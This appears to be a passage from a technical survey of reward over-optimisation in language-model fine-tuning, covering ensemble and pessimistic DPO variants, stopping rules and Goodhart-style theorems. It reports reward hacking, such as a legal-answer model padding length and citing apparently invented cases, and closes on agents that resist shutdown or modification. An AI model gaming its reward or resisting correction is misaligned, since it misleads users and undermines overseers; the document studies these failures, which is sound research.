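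Taking the lowest score protects against over-optimisation if, for each response, at least one ensemble member doesn't overrate it. If errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all five members would overrate a given response only about 3% of the time. But Coste and colleagues trained all five on the same comparisons from the same pretrained model, varying only the random seed, so the members can easily share a mistake, such as overrating long answers. If each error is the sum of a shared part and an independent Gaussian part, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations of the independent part below the mean score, but it still includes the full shared error. Optimisation then selects for responses that every member overrates.

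Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. A natural explanation for why ensembles only partly work is that their members share errors.

### PEPO

In February 2026, Barla and colleagues introduced pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), which applies pessimism to an ensemble of DPO policies. It works without a reward model or any assumption about which model wrote the data.

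1. Split the preference pairs into $L$ disjoint subsets of equal size, so that sampling errors in one subset don't carry over to another.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss. A small constant added to the margin means that a given preference requires less movement. The policies share one frozen network and differ only in small sets of added weights.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after a correction that puts their implicit rewards on a common scale. Then rescale the results to sum to one.
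4. Nobody can compute that rescaling over all possible responses, so use rejection sampling. Draw a response from one policy and accept it with probability equal to the lowest value divided by that policy's own.

Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, another gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, and we ignore the correction. The minima are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15. The second and third responses, which only one policy favours, lose most of the probability that policy gave them. The minima add up to 0.65, so the sampler accepts 65% of its draws, and it would accept fewer if the policies disagreed more.

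Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee in the tabular setting, where there are finitely many prompts and responses and each response has its own adjustable probability. The shortfall is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{N}},$$

where $C^*$ measures how well the data cover the target policy, $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses, and $N$ is the number of pairs. For a language model, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible texts, so the bound is vacuous.

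The proof also assumes that each pair appears many times and that the copies are spread evenly over the subsets. In most preference datasets a pair appears once, so only one member is trained on it. If a response appears in none of the subsets, the loss doesn't constrain any member's probability for it, and the proof doesn't seem to cover this case. Members that start from the same network may then all raise the probability of the same bad response, and taking the minimum wouldn't prevent this.

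The theory requires more ensemble members than people use in practice. For a test problem with one prompt and 20 responses, its formula gives 32 members at 95% confidence, but three worked best. Each extra member leaves less data for the others.

The large experiments used a less compute-intensive rule that takes the minimum and rescales at every token. Barla and colleagues argue that this rule is even more pessimistic and so keeps the guarantee. But rescaling at each token doesn't account for how much the members will disagree later in the response, so it produces a different distribution from the one in the theorem.

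They trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mixture of models including GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's win rate rose and levelled off. PEPO used three ensemble members for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for each of two 7-billion-parameter models. They report that PEPO also performs well at 34 billion parameters. The table gives win rates at each method's best epoch.

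| Model | PEPO (token by token) | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The margins of error are about 1.5 points, but they don't include variation between training runs, since every run used the same seed. Barla and colleagues say the lead arises because the other two methods lose their guarantees when another model wrote the data. That is right for χPO but less clear for the supervised term, which needs only samples of the preferred responses, and the dataset supplies those.

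PEPO's main drawback is the computation it needs to generate answers. With exact rejection sampling, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training went on, and the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. Evaluating one model on the 805 prompts took about 80 hours on an A100 processor, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token rule. Even the faster token-by-token rule has to run every ensemble member for each token. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so developers can't train the result further.

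### SquaredPO and likelihood displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for a different purpose, to stop the preferred response from losing probability along with the rejected one. They consider penalties of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

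KL divergence has $f(t) = t\log t$. Each choice of $f$ gives a DPO-style loss in which the derivative $f'$ replaces the logarithm.

Pipano and colleagues prove that the loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. This explains in general terms why DPO and χPO can both permit a policy that moves probability to responses outside the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimal policy gives every response in the data at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c \le 1$ is the point at which $f$ is lowest. For $t\log t$, $c$ is 0.37, so every response in the data loses at least 63% of its reference probability. They therefore require $f$ to be lowest at 1 or above, and call this condition necessary for preventing displacement.

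The condition is not sufficient. The function $t\log t - t + 1$ generates the same KL divergence, because probability ratios average 1 under the reference policy. It also gives the same DPO loss, because the extra constant in the derivative cancels within the margin. Its minimum is at exactly 1, so plain DPO meets the condition when KL divergence is written this way, but it still suffers from displacement. For the same reason, the condition is necessary only for a particular way of writing the penalty, not for the loss that developers minimise.

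Their method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$. With $z_w$ and $z_l$ for the two responses' probabilities relative to the reference policy, the margin is

$$m = \beta\left[\frac{\log z_w}{z_w} - \frac{\log z_l}{z_l}\right].$$

SquaredPO's practical advantage may be that it reaches a given margin with smaller changes in log-probability. If the preferred response's probability stays fixed and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO reaches a margin of 5 only when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats, while SquaredPO reaches it after a fall of 2.9. Its gradient therefore fades before either log-probability has changed much. But the loss can still fall when both responses become less likely. For example, halving the preferred response's probability and quartering the rejected one's raises the margin from 0 to 0.42.

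Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. They report less displacement and over-optimisation than with DPO, and competitive results on standard benchmarks.

### Conformal pessimism

Pessimism can also apply to the labels. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into sets of plausible outcomes with a known rate of failure.

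1. Train a pilot policy with DPO on part of the labelled data.
2. On a separate labelled set, record how improbable the pilot found each label, and set a threshold that all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels meet. For a new pair, the plausible outcomes are those within the threshold. There may be one, both or neither.
3. Convert these outcomes into a range of reward differences. If only "the first response wins" is plausible, the range contains every difference that gives the first response at least a $1-\gamma/\alpha$ chance of winning, where $\alpha$ is the allowed failure rate for the range.
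4. Train the final policy on new pairs without labels, maximising its expected log-likelihood under the worst reward difference in each range.

With $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, a clear pair has a target win probability of 87%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.87. If both outcomes are plausible, the target margin is zero. Plain DPO would keep widening the margin in both cases.

The guarantee requires calibration pairs and new pairs to come from the same distribution, and preferences to follow the assumed model. Under these conditions, the true reward difference falls outside its range at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. If the model's probabilities are off by $\Delta$ on average, the limit becomes $\alpha(1+\Delta/\gamma)$. With the values above, an error of 5 percentage points raises the limit from 30% to 68%.

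The ranges give no information about responses unlike those in the calibration data, and the final policy may write such responses. The bound on the policy's shortfall therefore contains a coverage coefficient that takes the worst case over every policy in the class. LatentCP-DPO is pessimistic about uncertain labels but not about uncovered responses, so it lacks the single-policy protection of the methods above. Liu, Xu and colleagues also prove that its pessimism can leave a bias that no amount of unlabelled data removes.

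On rankings of chatbot answers, LatentCP-DPO's accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. Its clearest benefit appeared in a test with 20% of the labels flipped and a half-billion-parameter model trained for up to 16 epochs. Between epochs 4 and 8, DPO's loss on the noisy labels fell from 0.33 to 0.11, while its accuracy on clean test labels dropped from 57.1% to 54.1%. LatentCP-DPO's accuracy stayed near 57.4%. This result shows protection against overfitting, because the test measured agreement with held-out labels and not the quality of generated text. Stopping DPO at epoch 4 would have brought it within half a point of LatentCP-DPO.

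## Early stopping and limits on optimisation

If the true objective rises and then falls during training, a developer can avoid over-optimisation by stopping at the peak, but it is difficult to know when the peak has arrived. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty achieved little more than early stopping.

### Why validation loss misses the peak

Stopping when the loss on held-out data rises, the usual guard against overfitting, doesn't work here because that loss is still the surrogate. In the earlier example with true loss $L = x^2$ and bound $U = 2(x-1)^2 + 2$, the true loss is lowest at $x = 0$, where the bound is still falling by 4 per unit of $x$. Neither the bound's value nor its slope shows that the true loss has reached its minimum.

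*EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules on simulated fine-tuning jobs, some healthy and some over-optimised. A rule based on scores from a separate downstream evaluation had 98% precision and stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Two other rules stopped runs when the loss plateaued or at a fixed point. One stopped far too many healthy runs, and the other stopped only half as many over-optimised ones. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison on real training runs.

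Finding the peak requires a measurement that scores fresh outputs from the current policy and whose errors are unrelated to the surrogate's. It also requires a large sample: if accuracy is near 50%, detecting a 5-point fall at two standard errors takes about 800 questions per checkpoint. Picking the best of many checkpoints by their noisy scores also brings back the optimizer's curse, so the chosen checkpoint needs a second test on new questions.

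Even exact measurements of the expected true reward may not show whether a fall is final. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this reward has at most one interior peak or trough as optimisation increases. The argument places conditions on how the policy changes, but its only assumption about the true reward is that it is bounded. That isn't enough for the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose four responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities in the ratio 1,000,000 : 100,000 : 1,000 : 1. As $\beta$ decreases, the expected true reward rises from 0.09 to 0.61 at $\beta = 0.3$, falls to 0.39 at $\beta = 0.17$ and then rises to 0.96 at $\beta = 0.1$, so stopping at the first fall would miss the higher reward.

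### The geometry of achievable behaviour

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward during training. The paper describes a policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected reward is then the weighted sum $\eta \cdot R$. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state.

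In this picture, each reward is a direction. Inside the polytope, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose there are two equally common prompts with two possible answers each. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of giving the first answer to the first and second prompts respectively, so the achievable policies form a square. The proxy is $2p + q$ and the true reward is $2p - q$.

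| $(p, q)$ | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.75) | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

At first both probabilities rise, with $p$ rising twice as fast. Once $p$ reaches 1, the only way to raise the proxy is to raise $q$, which lowers the true reward.

A path through a larger polytope can hit many faces, turning at each one. Each turn reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance, so the path points less and less in the proxy's direction and true reward becomes more likely to fall.

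Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the truth, and made proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. The true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they made the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real reward models cause a decline.

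### A stopping rule based on the angle between rewards

Suppose the developer knows that the proxy and the true reward are at most an angle $\theta$ apart. A step at angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy by $\|R\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance, where $R$ is the proxy after removing any part that no policy can affect. A true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy can fall on this step only if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

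$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin\theta\,\|R\|,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round.)

In the example, the angle is 53° and the threshold is 1.79. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 1 along the edge, so the rule stops at the peak. If the developer had wrongly believed the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would have been 0.76, and training would have continued to the corner.

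If $\theta$ is correct, the true reward can't fall before the rule stops training. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also falls steadily, the chosen policy has the highest worst-case true reward of any on the path. Otherwise, the rule may stop too soon, but it still prevents a decline. If $\theta$ is too small, training may over-optimise as much as it would without the rule.

The rule can lose much of the available reward because it stops early enough to prevent a decline under every true reward within the angle. The reward $0.4p + 2.2q$ is also 53° from the proxy, but it keeps rising along the edge, so stopping at the same point would give up 0.55 of an available gain of 1.3. In the experiments, the rule prevented a decline every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was more accurate. In the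 four fifths of experiments without a decline, stopping early could only lose reward.

Applying the rule to a language model would be hard. Occupancy measures would cover every possible text, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that estimating them from samples can be resource-intensive and noisy. They suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgements. But for a single prompt, $\cos\theta$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible responses, weighted equally, and almost all of those responses are gibberish. A high correlation on ordinary answers therefore puts no useful limit on $\theta$.

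### Running correlation as a warning sign

A correlation over the policy's own responses is easier to measure, and it indicates whether further optimisation will help. For the KL-regularised optimum $\pi$, with true reward $r^*$ and proxy $\hat r$,

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r^*, \hat r).$$

The true reward therefore peaks where the covariance changes from positive to negative. In the three-response example from the first section, the correlation is 0.88 under the reference policy, falls to about zero at $\beta = 0.035$, where true quality peaks, and reaches −1.0 at $\beta = 0.01$. The identity is exact only for the ideal optimum, and its covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt.

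In their experiment on legal questions, Sahoo and Shenk tracked the correlation between the surrogate reward and the true reward, which was the signed score, over a moving window of 128 responses. It stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. Sampling error at this window size is about 0.09, so the final value doesn't show that the two rewards had become negatively correlated. The window also mixed responses to about 16 prompts, which adds noise. Since the correlation was low from early on, a developer who had the correct answers could probably have found the problem before training by scoring the original model's responses.

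Accuracy gave a clearer signal. On 84 held-out questions, it fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45 of a 476-step run. The first drop is within sampling error, but the total drop is a little over two standard errors. The KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. A developer watching accuracy could have prevented the damage by stopping within the first tenth of the run, but no checkpoint did better than the original model's 50%.

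The model did learn what the score rewarded. Average length rose from 107 to 193 words, legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08 per response, and citations from 0.06 to 0.61. Three other diagnostics failed to give a reliable warning:

- A score for how lawyerly a response looked depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as accuracy collapsed.
- A check on the form of citations passed all 12 case names found in one test. One of them, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Only a search of a case database could show whether the cases exist.
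- A measure of proxy gains without matching true gains used the first 10% of training as its healthy baseline, but accuracy was already falling by then.

Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy. Accuracy meets this condition, but measuring it requires correct answers, which a developer could also use in the reward. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a correctness term would need a weight of more than about 2 before a short correct answer could compete with a long, citation-filled one.

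Reward-hacking detectors that don't need correct answers would be more useful for open-ended tasks. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early stopping guided by such a detector gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a higher win rate than a KL penalty did. GPT-4 judged the answers and also labelled which ones were hacking, so its systematic errors could affect both the win rates and the labels.

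### When the proxy omits something people value

The results so far concern particular proxies, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising any incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy rewards only some of them. Each attribute has a floor, and a shared resource constraint limits them all. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one that the proxy rewards.

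Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy rewards only revenue and engagement, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. If the optimiser raises the first two attributes equally and lowers the other two equally, utility rises to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5) and then falls to 14.1 at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0).

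Their main theorem is stronger. Utility eventually falls below any chosen level if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor and a compactness condition holds. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than the chosen level.

The result depends on the assumption that the attributes compete for resources. In the model, lowering diversity or well-being always frees resources that can be used to raise revenue. This is plausible when the resource is a fixed number of places on a screen. But if unhappy users leave and revenue falls as a result, protecting well-being helps to maximise revenue, even though the proxy omits well-being.

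Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a lower limit on the attributes can prevent the harm even when compactness holds. Suppose utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and neither attribute can fall below zero. Optimising the proxy gives a utility of about 4.25, which is worse than a start at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but better than a start at (2, 2), where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can clearly do harm under such functions.

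Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. If the condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. This gives a better account of when harm occurs, but it nearly assumes the conclusion, because convergence already drives the omitted attributes to their floors. Whether the condition holds is an empirical question about each proxy. The results also cover only the long run, so they don't show how soon the decline begins.

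Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that limited optimisation can raise utility. At any moment, the proxy should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resources. If the optimiser wastes nothing, a small enough increase in this proxy also raises utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as the other two attributes, so the proxy is good. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four are equally sensitive, and it is time to stop or change the proxy.

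Neth points out that calculating sensitivities requires knowing the true utility function. A less demanding rule is to stop optimising when utility starts to fall, build a better proxy and try again. This requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling, but harm may appear after a delay, and utility may fall for reasons unrelated to the optimisation.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

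Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure incompleteness in bits. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes, and compare it with two baselines. The first is a policy that ignores both the environment and the designer's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over. The second is capable optimisation of an arbitrary reward, which does much worse because it rearranges the world for no good purpose. They define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold $v$, which lies between the two baselines' expected true rewards.

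Let $u$ be roughly the value of optimising an arbitrary reward, and let $a$ be the highest attainability of any outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. The factor $1/a$ appears because the agent may be unable to reach any particular good outcome, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

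With $v = 0.5$ and $u = 0.01$, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be attained with probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which isn't prohibitive. If the limit is one in $10^{15}$, it needs about 290 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, reasoning that describing one outcome might take terabytes. But singling out a safe outcome takes far less information than describing it in full, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, singling one out takes about 10 bits.

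The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. A second version groups similar outcomes and gives each group a single reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, but they assume that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. A group such as "the power stays on" contains many outcomes, and a capable agent could usually reach at least one. If $a$ is 0.5 for some group, the minimum is under 5 bits. The case for inevitable catastrophe depends heavily on how well preferences generalise, although the theorem gives only a lower limit, so a proxy that meets it might still be unsafe.

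Their third theorem concerns weaker optimisation, where a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the harmless baseline. If some baseline policies are truly better than others, then for any positive information budget, however small, some proxy and some strength of optimisation do better than the baseline. This is because, by the covariance identity above, the first small increase in optimisation raises the true reward whenever the proxy tends to favour the better baseline policies. The theorem doesn't identify the right strength, so a developer still has to find where the true reward peaks.

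Marklund and colleagues propose updating the proxy as the agent acts, a case their theorem doesn't cover. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to systems that have finished training, since a model with frozen weights may not be maximising anything.

### The case for a limit set in advance

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can tell beforehand when further optimisation will become harmful. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, and the objective never captures everything the developer intends. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the effect of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the resulting error distribution. Nobody can know that tail because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that active harm is a "plausible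 default", and propose stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

They are right that the proxy alone can't show when further optimisation becomes harmful, but their case for harm as the default is weaker. The tail results cover particular families of distributions, as they acknowledge. Kwa and colleagues found no clear heavy tails in the reward models they tested, although the true objective can decline without heavy tails. The evidence doesn't establish whether harm is the default.

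The same lack of information limits the proposed remedies, because a developer who can't locate the point where further optimisation becomes harmful can't tell whether a safety margin is wide enough. The evidence for restricting model capacity is mixed. The smallest DPO model that Rafailov and colleagues trained declined soonest, while Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked in fewer steps.

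Rules with guarantees avoid having to locate the peak by assuming a limit on the proxy's error. Karwowski and colleagues assume a maximum angle, and the square-root bound for KL penalties requires a scale for the error's tails. Setting the KL budget from the amount of preference data requires a model of how rewards vary. Developers can test such assumptions on narrow tasks with checkable answers, but nobody has shown how to establish them for the full range of what people want from a general-purpose system.

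The harm from optimising past the peak depends on whether the developer can reverse it. In an ordinary fine-tuning run, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and mainly loses computation. Maier and colleagues are concerned with agents that resist correction because being shut down or modified would lower their score. If training produced such an agent, measuring the decline afterwards might be too late, so the developer would need a reliable limit on the proxy's error before training began.
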